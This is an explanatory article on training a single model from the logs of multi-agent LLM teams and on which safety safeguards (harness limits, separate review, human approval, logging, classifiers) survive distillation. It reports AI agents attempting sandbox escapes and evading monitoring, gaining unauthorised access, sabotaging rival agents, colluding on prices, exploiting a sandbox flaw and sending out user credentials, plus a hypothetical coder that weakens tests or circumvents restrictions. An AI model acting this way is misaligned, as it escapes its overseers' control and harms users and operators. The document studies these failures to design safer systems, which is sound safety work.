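# Distilling multi-agent trajectories into a single model: which safety properties survive

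## Amplification, distillation and teams of language-model agents

A language model takes in text and produces more text. Software can run it in a loop in which the model writes a command, a program carries it out, and the model reads the result before writing the next command. A model that uses tools in this way is called an agent. Developers now use teams of agents, in which one agent splits up a task and others carry out the parts. Some also train a single model on a team's records so that it can do the same work at lower cost. This is a form of distillation, which means training a model to reproduce the behaviour of another model or of a whole system.

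A team of agents can be safer than its members. One agent may review another's work, each agent may see only a small part of the job, the software may log every message, and a person may have to approve the last step. Much of that safety comes from how the parts connect, whereas distillation trains a single model. Which of the team's safety properties the trained model keeps, and how anyone could tell, are open questions that predate agent teams. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed building safe AI by repeatedly combining many copies of a model into a stronger system and then training a new model to imitate that system.

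### What a team consists of

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a typical design. When a user asks a question, a lead agent plans the research, creates several subagents and assigns each a part of the task. The subagents search in parallel and report back, and another agent adds the citations. Engineers call an agent that splits and assigns work in this way an orchestrator.

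Each agent works in its own context, the text the model can see when it produces its next output. Contexts are limited in length. Anthropic's system cut off anything beyond 200,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), so the lead agent saved its plan to a separate memory at the start. By default, agents also can't see each other's contexts. If a subagent spends an hour on an approach that fails, nothing about it appears in the lead agent's context unless the subagent includes it in its report.

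Ordinary software called the harness, rather than the model, handles this routing. It builds each context, passes messages, grants tools, runs checks and stops agents that run too long. A trajectory is the ordered record of a run's messages, actions and tool results. The training data for distillation comes from trajectories.

The main reason to distill teams is that they are expensive to run. Anthropic found that single agents used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems about fifteen times as many. A team led by the model Claude Opus 4 outperformed a lone Opus 4 by 90.2% on the company's internal research evaluation. Much of the benefit seems to come from using more tokens, since token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. In June 2025 Anthropic still thought most coding was a poor fit for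 teams, but that judgement now looks wrong. In November 2026, according to TechRadar's *It feels like working with another staff-level engineer*, more than 1,000 agents wrote, tested and reviewed code for eight days and produced a working prototype of an operating system.

### A software maintenance team

In an invented example, a small team keeps a company's software working. A supplier has just released a new version of a library, a package of ready-made code, without a function that the company's program calls in many places.

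The orchestrator reads the request, decides what needs doing and writes an assignment. The coder edits a copy of the program and runs the tests, but cannot deploy the changed program. The reviewer starts with an empty context and receives the request, the proposed change and the test results, but not the coder's reasoning, so it does not see any faulty reasoning that led the coder to a bad change. As a final gate, the harness holds the deployment credentials and releases them only after a person has approved the change. The harness also logs every message.

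Real developers run teams much like this one. *Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory* (Groth, 2026) describes an orchestrator that builds nothing itself and opens a separate, visible thread for each piece of work. For a while, a green mark in a thread's title meant that a pull request (a proposed code change) was waiting for Groth's decision. In two weeks the agents made more commits (saved changes) to one of Groth's apps than Groth had made in five years, and Groth became the bottleneck. Because human review is the slowest part of such a team, anyone who wants to make the team cheaper or faster has a reason to reduce human review first.

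### The original scheme

*Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Cotra, 2018) is the standard short account of Christiano's proposal. It begins with a trade-off between capability and safety. A developer can train a system on a broad goal, for instance by rewarding it whenever the user is satisfied. The system can then discover strategies that no person would have thought of, but the reward is only a proxy for what the user cares about, and a strong enough system may earn it in disastrous ways. Alternatively, the developer can train the system to imitate a careful person, which is safer but limits the system to roughly that person's ability.

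The proposal tries to escape the trade-off in small steps. A human overseer, H, trains a first model, A[0], to do a job as H would do it. Cotra's example is a personal assistant. A[0] is no wiser than H, but it is faster and H can run many copies. So H hands the client's meeting schedule to one copy, lunch to another and the budget to a third, then combines the results into decisions better than H could reach alone. This larger system is Amplify(H, A[0]). Training then produces a new model, A[1], that quickly reproduces the larger system's results. H goes back to work with copies of A[1], and the cycle repeats:

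A[n+1] = Distill(Amplify(H, A[n]))

H is the same human throughout; only the assistants change.

Each step makes up for a weakness of the other. The reason to trust the amplified system is that each decision inside it comes from H or from a model acting as H would, but the system is slow because every answer takes many model calls and some of H's time. The distilled model is fast, but the only reason to trust it is that it learned from the amplified system. Without distillation, the computation needed grows rapidly with each round of amplification. A commenter on Cotra's post worked out that if A[0] is useless and H uses two copies in each round, A[n] imitates a group of 2^n − 1 people, or 1,023 people after ten rounds. Without amplification, the distilled model would imitate H but never surpass H's abilities.

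Cotra compares the cycle to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. In that program, a neural network suggests moves, a search procedure runs the network many times to find better ones, and the network then learns to predict the moves the search would select. The analogy is imperfect because a game of Go has a winner, which gives the program an outside measure of success that a task like "be a good personal assistant" lacks.

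Cotra writes that the scheme can work only if distillation and amplification each preserve alignment (the match between what a system does and what H wants) and at least some people can keep improving their results by delegating. In 2018, nobody had shown that any of these three conditions held. Developers of agent teams now use distillation, so the first condition applies to their work.

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) ran the first experiments in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. They trained a model, X, to answer questions. H, a hand-written algorithm standing in for a human, broke each question into subquestions, copies of X answered those, and H combined the answers. To reduce the number of calls to H, a second model learned to imitate H from these transcripts, then generated more examples with X. The tasks were five toy problems, such as finding the length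 of the shortest path between two points in a network of 64. X learned all five almost as quickly as a model trained on the true answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to H, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of labelled examples. The experiments show that the cycle can be stable and efficient, but they cannot show that it preserves anyone's values, because the tasks did not involve values.

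X was trained only on pairs of questions and final answers, never on the subquestions in between. The paper describes the decomposition as "discarded as an artifact of training" and says that what X learns will generally not mirror it. It counts this as an advantage, because solving a problem whole is often more efficient than solving it in pieces. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) likewise describes the end product as a fully automated system. Under the original plan, the team's structure was never expected to survive inside the student. The plan relied on the answers being ones that H's team would have given. A maintenance model trained in the same way would see requests and finished changes that had all passed review, but not the reviews themselves.

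### Where present teams depart from it

The parts of the scheme correspond to parts of the maintenance team roughly as follows.

| Original scheme | Maintenance team |
|---|---|
| H, who splits the task and combines the answers | The orchestrator, which is a model; a person appears only at the gate |
| Copies of A[n] | The coder and the reviewer |
| Tools and external memory | The program's files, the tests, the harness |
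| Amplify(H, A[n]) | The whole team at work |
| A[n+1] | A single model trained on the team's trajectories |

The first row is the weakest. Christiano and his co-authors put a human in the process because they had no external objective. What counted as a good answer was implicit in how the human combined the pieces. They expected that a sophisticated X might one day choose the subquestions itself, and in many current teams a model already does. Punto Informatico's *Claude Fable 5.2 progetta un sistema operativo completo* reports that 1,000 agents turned a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form in about 30 hours with minimal human intervention. That little intervention is acceptable for a theorem because a proof checker can verify the result. In a domain without one, the original reason to trust the amplified system is mostly gone, and trust has to rest on the harness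 and on whatever the models learned before they were put in the team.

Task success has usually replaced human judgement as the test of what is worth imitating. In *AgentArk*, Luo, Jin and colleagues (2026) had copies of one model debate a problem and kept the lines of reasoning that reached the verified answer, favouring especially those in which an agent corrected its initial mistake after criticism. This is sensible for mathematics problems. For the maintenance team, the equivalent filter keeps runs whose changes pass the tests. If the reviewer finds a security hole that nobody can fix and the team gives up, the filter discards that run, although it may be the best example of caution in the collection. It could also keep a run in which the coder quietly weakened a test.

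The training is often less narrow than the scheme requires. Cotra required distillation to use techniques that introduce no new behaviour. In *AgentArk*, the method with the most consistent gains uses reinforcement learning, which rewards the student for its own attempts instead of having it copy the teacher's. *Chain-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) also follows imitation with reinforcement learning, on tasks whose results a program can verify. No team demonstrated whatever the student picks up during reinforcement learning.

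Unlike X, the student in these newer methods is trained on intermediate reasoning as well as answers. This favours safety because the training data can at least include a record of criticism and correction.

The members of a team can also be different models. In July 2026 The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost* reported on a team in which the expensive model Claude Fable 5 plans and the cheaper Sonnet 5 carries out the work. On BrowseComp the team reached 96% of Fable 5's performance at 46% of the cost. This saving involved no distillation, so the work is still done by a team.

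### The question in symbols

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (a different group from the one behind *AgentArk*), offer a notation that makes the problem easy to state. They write a working agent system as a triple:

(M, R, H)

M is the model or models, including everything they have learned. R is the set of reusable objects outside the models, such as memories, instructions, skills and programs. From here on, H is the harness rather than Christiano's human. Whether something belongs to R or H depends on its role when the system runs. A review checklist in a file belongs to R, while the code that runs the checklist before every deployment, and blocks the deployment if an item fails, belongs to H.

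For the maintenance team, M contains the weights of the orchestrator, the coder and the reviewer. R contains the tests and the team's notes on the program. H starts the reviewer with an empty context, keeps the log and controls access to the deployment credentials. The person who approves changes is not part of the triple, but H enforces that person's decision.

In the survey's terms, distillation can alter any of the student's three parts. Training a single model on trajectories alters one:

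(M, R, H) → (M′, R′, H′), where training sets only M′

R′ and H′ are whatever the developer chooses to put around the new model. A safeguard is any feature of a system that prevents, catches or exposes harmful actions. When the training target is M′ alone, a safeguard in H may vanish or leave a habit in M′ that resembles it. The developer may also rebuild the safeguard in H′, but then the training had nothing to do with its survival. A habit differs from a rule because it allows exceptions. If the team's rule is that no deployment happens before a person approves it, a student with the matching habit usually asks first but may sometimes deploy without asking.

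The survey's definition of good distillation shows why the loss could pass unnoticed. Luo and colleagues define an agent's competence as its expected score on a set of tasks:

Comp = E[u(q, τ)]

Here q is a task, τ is the trajectory the agent produces, and u is a score that can include success and economy. The ideal knowledge to transfer maximises the student's competence minus a penalty for complexity, so anything that adds complexity without raising the score should be removed. By that standard the approval gate should go, because it takes time and the person says yes on the great majority of days. A developer could write u so that an unapproved deployment lowers the score heavily, which would make the gate worth keeping. But someone would have to think of doing this for each safeguard.

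### Three kinds of student

"A single model" can mean three different things once the training is over, and the safeguards fare differently in each.

The first is one model in one context, like the students in *AgentArk*. The main experiments used five debating agents, and the trained student then worked alone, reasoning through each problem in a single stretch of text. On average the students gained 4.8% over an untrained single agent and came close to the full debate's performance. A maintenance student of this kind reads the request, writes the change and perhaps looks it over, without a separate reviewer.

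The second is one model that plays several roles in one context. Li and colleagues trained models that call up different "agents" by themselves as they work, simulating a team inside one run. The maintenance version would write a section as the coder and then a section as the reviewer. Nothing in H′ separates the two roles, so the model writes the review having just read all of the coder's reasoning. This makes the text's close resemblance to the old team's partly misleading.

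The third kind of student is one model that the harness still runs in several contexts. The orchestrator, the coder and the reviewer share the same weights, but each starts from its own text and receives only what the harness passes on. Many large teams are ordinarily set up this way. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* describes 1,000 agents, all of them Fable, working on the Fermat proof. Christiano's scheme also does this between rounds, when copies of A[1] go back to work under the human. The number of contexts stays the same, so such a student saves money only if the new model is cheaper to run than the old ones. The advantage is that the reviewer still starts with an empty context.

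Any of the three students can run with or without the approval gate, a harness that withholds the deployment credentials until a person approves.

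## Where the safeguards of an overseen team are located

One way to locate a safeguard is to imagine replacing the team's model with a careless one and leaving everything else unchanged. The careless model takes any route that finishes the task and doesn't check what else it breaks, but it has no hostile plan. Safeguards that still work after the swap are in the harness, and those that disappear were in the weights. A few safeguards still work if one agent becomes careless but fail if all of them do. These depend on a relation between separate processes, where a process is one running agent with its own context.

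Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment close to this swap. The company trained a large model on 80 environments in which a model could score well by cheating, then put it through simulated security incidents. The model tried to break out of its sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach), attacked other systems and repeatedly tried to get around monitoring. Before the extra training, the same model did not misbehave to that degree in the simulations. Another model simulated the computer throughout, so the experiment doesn't show whether a real sandbox would have held. It does suggest that good behaviour in a given harness can depend heavily on the weights.

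### The safeguards one at a time

In the maintenance team, the harness decides what each agent reads. An agent can't leak a customer record that it never received, and malicious instructions hidden in a web page directly reach only the agent that opens the page. The harness limits what even a careless model reads, but a careless subagent may still copy all of that into its report. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* notes that subagents can shield the main agent from untrusted text by passing on only the facts. It also warns that an attacker's instruction gains credibility when a subagent repeats it, if the main agent trusts subagents' reports more than it would trust a web page.

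A student that works in one context has to read everything the team read. Red Hat (2026) gives the example of a single agent that reads customer requests containing personal information, then performance figures, then reports of past incidents, and keeps all of it in one memory.

Limits on tools are simpler. Even a careless coder cannot deploy, because the harness never gave it the credentials. Merging the agents makes this harder to arrange. Red Hat's single agent holds credentials for three systems of differing sensitivity, although nobody would normally give deployment credentials to a program that searches logs. A student that does the whole team's work may therefore end up with more access than any member of the team had, so the developer has to keep some of the credentials outside it.

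A sandbox can also enforce its permissions correctly and still let data out if those permissions are too broad. The sandbox in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop product, allowed network traffic to the company's own servers because the product needs them to work. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could make Claude upload a user's documents to those servers under the attacker's account.

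Separate review catches mistakes that the coder misses in its own work. The harness holds a change back until the reviewer, which starts with an empty context, approves it. This still works if only the coder becomes careless. Training one model to do both jobs risks making the reviewer careless too, in which case the harness would still wait for approval, but the approval would not show that the change is sound.

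Even before distillation, two copies of a model are less independent than two people. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents started work on a game at the same moment, and 18 of them gave their branch (a separate line of changes to the code) the same name. Agents that choose the same name may also overlook the same security hole.

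The human approval gate guards against mistakes that all the agents share. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, treats approval checkpoints as something the harness provides, and a careless model can't approve its own requests at such a checkpoint. But the person can approve them too readily. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approved about 93% of its requests for permission, and Anthropic found that they paid less attention the more requests they saw. A careless agent makes the person's job harder if it writes the summary that the person reads.

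Logging works because messages between agents pass through the harness, so a careless agent can't keep one out of the record. Someone can use the log after a run to work out which agent went wrong and what the others had told it, but the log prevents nothing during the run. If an agent sends data out through a permitted channel, the log contains only an ordinary, authorised request. A student's actions are logged too, but there are no longer any handovers between agents to record, so an overseer has to rely on whatever the student writes down for itself.

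The harness can also stop one agent while the rest carry on. In the summer of 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, and Anthropic afterwards built a classifier to detect such attempts. When it flags one, the system blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person, all without needing the agent's cooperation. The stop still works with a single student, but it halts all the work, so an operator has more reason to hesitate.

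The remaining safeguard is the caution of the models themselves. A careful coder reports a failing test instead of weakening it, and asks when an instruction is unclear. Such habits matter most where no rule applies, and they can be strong. In a standard test of resistance to hidden malicious instructions, Anthropic found that single attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time. With 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses, attacks succeeded 5–6% of the time. The swap removes these habits by definition, but they are also the safeguard that a student is best placed to learn.

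| Safeguard | Location | What imitation could carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Limited context | Harness | A habit of leaving private or irrelevant material out of reports, though the student still reads it |
| Limited tool permissions | Harness | A habit of leaving certain tools alone |
| Separate review | Relation between processes, with a gate in the harness | The form of a review and a habit of rereading work |
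| Human approval | Harness, plus a person outside the system | A habit of stopping to ask |
| Logged messages | Harness | A habit of explaining each step in writing |
| Power to stop one agent | Harness, and it needs separate processes | A habit of stopping when told to |
| Cautious habits | Weights | The habits themselves, if the trajectories contain examples of them |

### What imitation can and cannot copy

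The right-hand column consists almost entirely of habits because the student learns by imitation. Training adjusts its weights so that, given a context like one in the trajectories, it produces an output like the one that followed. The student can therefore learn any regular link between what an agent reads and what it writes. It cannot imitate a permission or a second process, because neither is an output. A permission takes effect after the output, when the harness runs or blocks the command, and a second process is a separate model call with its own context.

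The trajectories also don't show how an agent would behave without the harness's restrictions. The coder in the maintenance team never held the deployment credentials, so no trajectory shows it waiting when it could have deployed. From the outside, a coder that can't deploy looks the same as one that chooses not to. If the developer gives the student those credentials, none of the coder's examples will cover its situation.

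Someone could reply that a model which never attempts a forbidden act needs no gate. As a point of logic this is right. If the chance of an attempt is zero, the gate only slows the work down, and a gate that a bored person opens 93% of the time may not be worth much anyway. The trouble is with "never". Let ε be the chance that any one action is a forbidden attempt, and m the share of attempts that the gate misses. Over n actions, the chance that at least one gets through is

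1 − (1 − mε)^n

where m is 1 if there is no gate and 0 if the gate is perfect. For its model Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, all of them aimed at finishing the user's task. With ε at 0.01% and no gate, the chance of at least one such action in 10,000 is 63%. Claude Code has an automatic approval system that misses about 17% of overeager actions, and a gate with that miss rate brings the figure down to 16%. The calculation treats actions as independent, whereas real failures probably cluster, so these numbers only give an idea of scale. Many of the actions would also be trivial.

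A model may also fail to recognise that an act is forbidden. In February 2026, in a planned security exercise, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup instructions but included a step to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The request came from the user, so it did not look like an attack, and a student model that had copied Claude's habits perfectly would have sent the credentials too. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and network traffic would have stopped Claude.

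The reply does have force, because gates fail too. An outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox to read files it should not have been able to reach. When the harness has a hole, the model's habits are the only safeguard left. A developer could reasonably drop the approval gate for changes that anyone can undo in a minute, provided the student's record is good. Deployment to customers is a poor candidate for dropping the gate, since the harm may come before anyone notices.

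### The controls on a team of 1,000 agents

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes the controls that Anthropic put around the 1,000 agents that reproduced its computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Each agent had a sandbox on its own virtual machine (software that behaves like a separate computer) with no internet access. The sandbox's only connection was to an outside gateway, which called the model and forwarded requests to the team's shared database and code repository. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed the team's actions offline. A grader checked each proof that an agent submitted to the main branch.

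All of these controls are outside the model that did the work, but some would restrain a careless model better than others. The sandbox and the gateway don't depend on anyone's judgement. The classifier is a second process that has to judge commands, so some bad ones would probably get past it. Martin and colleagues write that no single layer is enough to contain a team of agents.

According to *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026), a report in the Russian technology press, agents reconstructing the proof of Fermat's theorem broke the hardest statement alone into 2,418 subtasks, so a person probably could not have approved the work step by step.

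The team's hierarchy, by contrast, existed only in the prompt. Anthropic told one agent to lead by splitting up the problem and assigning the parts, and told the other 999 to expect work from the lead. According to the Russian report, the helpers later began to create their own subtasks and take them without waiting for orders. This did no harm and probably saved time. But the hierarchy, unlike the sandboxes, depended on the agents following their instructions, and it had loosened within a day or so.

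A student trained on the helpers' trajectories could learn to write proofs and claim tasks from a database, but it would not acquire a sandbox, a gateway or a monitor. Anthropic could still put the same safeguards around it, because none of them depends on which model is inside or how many there are.

### Whether the team is safe to begin with

This matters only if the team is worth imitating, and the experimental evidence on that is discouraging. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine agents running on the same model, in which a project manager split up the task and eight coders each wrote one part. The study tested five Claude models and ran each arrangement about 30 times per model.

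In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had two goals: to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. The experiment measured which goal the agents gave up, since no program could meet both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the first goal meant catching at least 27 of them. Treatment cost $4,000 per patient and a discharge cost $500, so treating 27 patients and discharging the rest would bring the average to $1,445, and treating more would raise it.

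The teams caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than single agents did. The drop was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, 36 for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. The models ranked differently on a second task, in which a news recommender had to balance gaining views against spreading misinformation. There, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap between team and single agent, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer could not have predicted these gaps by testing only single agents.

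Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Coders kept to their own parts, and often no agent ran the assembled program on real data. A team agent that noticed missed patients was also less likely than an agent working alone to try to fix the problem. Across the five models, the single agent's advantage was 24 points, but it fell to 4 after the analysis accounted for whether any agent had tested the whole program, found harm and attempted a repair. The model that labelled these behaviours had access to each run's outcome, which may have biased its labels, although it had to quote evidence for each. The same explanation fitted the recommender task less well.

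Separate review did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. Teams did best when the manager both wrote a safety specification before splitting up the task and made one coder a safety lead with authority to change any file. A similar pair of measures also worked best when teams of Opus 4.1 agents wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients.

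This is partly good news for distillation. A safety lead tests the whole program and repairs what is wrong, and a student could learn that behaviour from runs that included a safety lead. A student trained on runs of the ordinary team might instead learn to finish its part and leave the whole program untested, which would make it less safe than the same model working alone without distillation. The ordinary team was admittedly a weak teacher, since it had no reviewer and no human approval step.

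The effect of hiding the orchestrator from the other agents is less clear. In *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders*, Fukui (2026) ran 365 sessions of five Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents. Each group had a visible leader, a hidden orchestrator or no leader, and received either minimal or extensive ethical instructions. About half the sessions were discussions in which a building's management system made increasingly coercive demands on the residents. Under extensive instructions, groups with a hidden orchestrator scored almost one standard deviation higher than groups with a visible leader on what Fukui calls dissociation (Hedges' g = 0.975). The orchestrators scored far above their workers (d = 3.56), writing more in private and less in public. In the remaining sessions, the agents reviewed a software specification, usually with three planted errors,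 and every group given errors to find caught at least one.

This is weak evidence that hidden orchestrators are dangerous. The dissociation score adds the share of private text to a count of protective words and subtracts a count of sexual words, and it isn't clear what the result measures. Fukui also collected some of the data before registering the study, and every group passed the review task, so it couldn't reveal a difference between them. Still, a change in structure that clearly changed the agents' private text did not affect their scores on that task. A developer who compares a student with its teacher only on finished work could miss a similar change.

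Anthropic's experiments removed the hierarchy. In one, three copies of a model were each told to rewrite the same program in a different language, and none initially knew about the others. Over 120 runs per model, the agents regularly treated one another as saboteurs. They disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly killed rival programs. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. In another experiment, agents that set prices in a simulated market began to collude almost as soon as they had a private channel, and still matched prices to the penny without one. Unlike the members of a maintenance team, these agents were rivals. The ones fighting over the program also had administrator rights, so a harness with tighter permissions would have prevented much of the damage.

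A developer also can't count on one agent to report the others. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a real attack by a group of OpenAI agents that had shared exploits on a message board. It reports no evidence that any of them tried to report or stop the group.

None of these studies trained a student on the teams' runs, so we can only infer what a student would inherit from them. Another Anthropic result suggests that a student might improve on its teacher in one respect. Groups of four agents had to choose between two options when the decisive facts were scattered among them. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups on other models 17–36%, while a single agent with all the facts scored close to 100%. Limiting each agent's context protects secrets, but it can also keep a team from seeing that something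 is wrong. A student that reads everything in one context could notice a danger that no team member had the context to see, unless its training had taught it to look at one part at a time.

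## Turning a multi-agent run into training data for one model

Whether a student learns to consider the whole job or only one part of it depends a good deal on how the developer turns the team's logs into training text. The developer records runs, chooses which to use, formats each one as text, marks the parts the student should learn to write, and then trains the student. Developers mostly make these choices with test scores in mind, but the choices also determine which of the team's cautious habits the student can learn.

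### From the log to a text

Suppose the maintenance team receives the request about the new version of the library, and the orchestrator assigns the change to the coder. The coder runs the tests, finds the calls that fail and replaces the missing function everywhere with what looks like its successor. The test for the broken feature now passes, but the full set of tests shows that another feature has stopped working. The coder then tries to download the old version of the library, but the harness blocks the download because the coder's sandbox has no internet access. So the coder undoes its change and writes a wrapper, a short piece of code that accepts calls to the old function and carries them out with the new library. All the tests now pass. The reviewer objects that the wrapper copies customers' names into an error log. The coder fixes that, the reviewer agrees, a person approves the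 change, and the harness deploys it. Apart from the blocked download and the review, the coder's steps follow a single-agent example in the survey of agent distillation by Luo and colleagues.

The log contains what each of the three agents read and wrote. For *Chain-of-Agents*, Li and colleagues recorded which agent was active at each step, its reasoning before it acted, and its output. The survey's definition of a trace also includes the change each action made to the environment, since the tool's reply may not reveal it. For example, a command that deletes a file often returns nothing, in which case the messages alone don't reveal the deletion. The log includes the harness's refusal as an error message that the coder read, but it may not contain the rule behind the refusal.

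The student reads a single text, but the log holds three contexts. The simplest solution is to merge them in chronological order and put a label before each part. The training texts of Li and colleagues have labelled sections for plans, reasoning, tool calls, tool results, reflections and a double check of the answer. Merging usually involves cutting too. On ten questions from GAIA, a test of research tasks for AI assistants, the original team of agents used an average of 156,400 tokens per question, while the training texts had to fit within 32,768. Part of the team's total was probably the same material going to several agents, but Li and colleagues attribute the student's low token use to removing irrelevant and unhelpful content from the training data. A developer who applied that standard to the maintenance log could easily cut a remark by the reviewer that it had looked for leaked passwords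 and found none.

Merging also changes the context in which messages appear. The reviewer objected without seeing the coder's reasoning, but in the merged text the objection follows pages of it, so the student learns to object after reading that reasoning.

The alternative is to split the log and make each agent's context a separate training text. The reviewer's text, for example, begins with the reviewer's instructions and contains only what the reviewer saw. This suits a student that the harness will run in several contexts, but is less suitable for one that will work in a single context, because no training text shows the job from beginning to end.

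A developer may also have to split a run because it is too long, and where the cut falls matters. Suppose the orchestrator writes at the start that the coder may skip the slow tests today because another team is running them. If a training text begins after that message, the student trains on a coder that skips the slow tests for no apparent reason. If the cut instead removes an instruction to be careful, the student may learn to be careful without being told.

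### Which tokens the student learns to write

Training on one of these texts means lowering a quantity called the loss:

L(θ) = −Σ m_t · log p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}), summed over t = 1, …, N

The text consists of N tokens, x_1 to x_N, and θ stands for the student's weights. The student reads the tokens before position t and gives every possible next token a probability, and p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}) is the probability it gives to the token that actually comes next in the log. The penalty is the negative logarithm of this probability, so it grows as the probability falls, from about 0.11 at a probability of 0.9 to 2.3 at 0.1. The loss mask m_t equals 1 where the student should learn to produce the token and 0 where it should only read it. Training computes the loss for many texts and changes θ a little each time to lower the average.

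A token with a loss mask of 0 still affects what the student learns, because the student reads it before predicting the tokens that follow. For example, a student can learn to respond to an error message without learning to write one.

The usual practice is to mask whatever the tools return. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2025) did this in *Distilling LLM Agent into Small Models with Retrieval and Code Tools*, when they trained small models on the runs of a single, larger agent. Li and colleagues did it for their team of agents, to keep noise from the environment out of the training. Their published code controls the mask with a single setting and the name of the section type to ignore. Masking also matters for safety, because a student that has learned to write test results could write that the tests passed without running them.

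For the maintenance run, the mask decides the following.

| Part of the run | Writer | Mask | What the student learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command to download the old library | Coder | 1 | To try the download |
| Refusal | Harness | 0 | Nothing about writing refusals, but it reads this one |
| Decision to undo the change | Coder | 1 | To change course after a refusal |
| Objection about customers' names | Reviewer | 0 or 1 | With 0, to answer objections; with 1, to write them as well |
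| Approval | Person | 0 | To go ahead once approval is there |

The last row is easy to get wrong. In a merged log, the person's approval is just another labelled section. If the developer masks only the tool results, training teaches the student to write the approval itself and carry on instead of waiting for the person's answer. The harness's gate, if there is one, would still hold.

The mask can use graded weights instead of simply including or excluding each decision. The formula in Luo and colleagues' survey allows each decision to be weighted by its validity, difficulty or importance. A developer could give ten times the usual weight to the moment when the coder accepts the refusal. The weighting is mathematically simple, but finding those moments in thousands of logs is difficult.

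### Which runs the developer keeps

Before any of this, the developer throws most of the awkward runs away. *Chain-of-Agents* has one of the better documented filters. Its teacher was OAgents, an open-source multi-agent system for research tasks, and Li and colleagues filtered its runs in four stages:

1. They dropped runs with fewer than five interactions between agents and tools, as too simple.
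2. They dropped runs with wrong answers, redundant tool inputs or a failure to follow instructions, the last even when the answer was right.
3. They kept fewer of the runs in which no agent reflected on its work. For mathematics and programming they dropped such runs altogether.
4. On search and question-answering tasks, they added extra copies of runs in which the checking agent gave the first answer a low score and the team then reasoned its way to the right one.

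This left 16,433 trajectories for web research and question answering, each with 5 to 20 agent steps. A separate set for mathematics and programming was several times larger.

This filter was meant to raise test scores, but it also favours safe behaviour somewhat. The second stage rejects correct answers that an agent reached by ignoring its instructions, and the fourth favours runs in which criticism had an effect. Kang and colleagues, by comparison, took one run per question and discarded it if the answer was wrong. However, the instructions were about how to carry out a research task, and a language model judged whether the team had followed them. A judge that reads only the log can't detect anything the log leaves out. Some traits may also pass through a filter because they aren't expressed in the text.

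Less obviously, filtering for success can remove the runs in which an agent responds to a refusal by stopping. Suppose the maintenance team does 1,000 runs, and the harness refuses an action in 100 of them. In 40 of these, the coder stops and reports that the job needs access it doesn't have. In 55 it finds a permitted alternative, and in 5 it finds a way round the restriction. The other 900 runs succeed without a refusal. A filter that keeps every run with a finished, working change keeps 960 runs, including the 5 in which the coder got round the restriction, and drops the 40 in which it stopped.

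The team stopped after 40% of refusals, but the filter removed those runs, so no agent in the training data stops after a refusal. Removing them also raised the share of workarounds from 5% to 8% of the runs with a refusal, although the filter added no workarounds. A student that imitates these runs perfectly will learn to keep going after every refusal.

A stricter filter that also drops runs with errors removes the other 60 and leaves only the smooth successes. The student's training data then contains no blocked actions. The first time one of its actions is blocked after deployment, its response depends on what it learned before distillation. That may be enough, since many models have had plenty of safety training, but the team's good example would have contributed nothing. In their survey, Luo and colleagues make the same point about capability, that a corpus of clean successes can lack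 the diagnosis and repair an agent needs when something fails.

So it seems better to keep the runs in which something went wrong and an agent corrected it. But the log contains the mistake as well as the correction, and if the mask is 1 for everything the coder wrote, the student learns to produce both. Each training step makes it a little more likely to try the forbidden download and a little more likely to back down when refused. If the developer puts the student in a sandbox with internet access, the download succeeds, and there is no error message to prompt the student to back down.

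The remedy is to set the mask to 0 for the mistaken command and leave it at 1 for the response, so that the student reads the mistake but learns only the repair. A program can do this automatically for commands the harness refused, because the harness can identify them. Bad judgement is harder to label. The coder's first change, which replaced the function everywhere, was reasonable to try and looks like a mistake only because a later test failed. Li and colleagues masked only the tool results and deliberately raised the share of runs with a poor first answer. Their students probably learned to imitate the poor first answers to some extent, although the experiments don't separate that effect from the benefit of seeing corrections.

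### What the students gained

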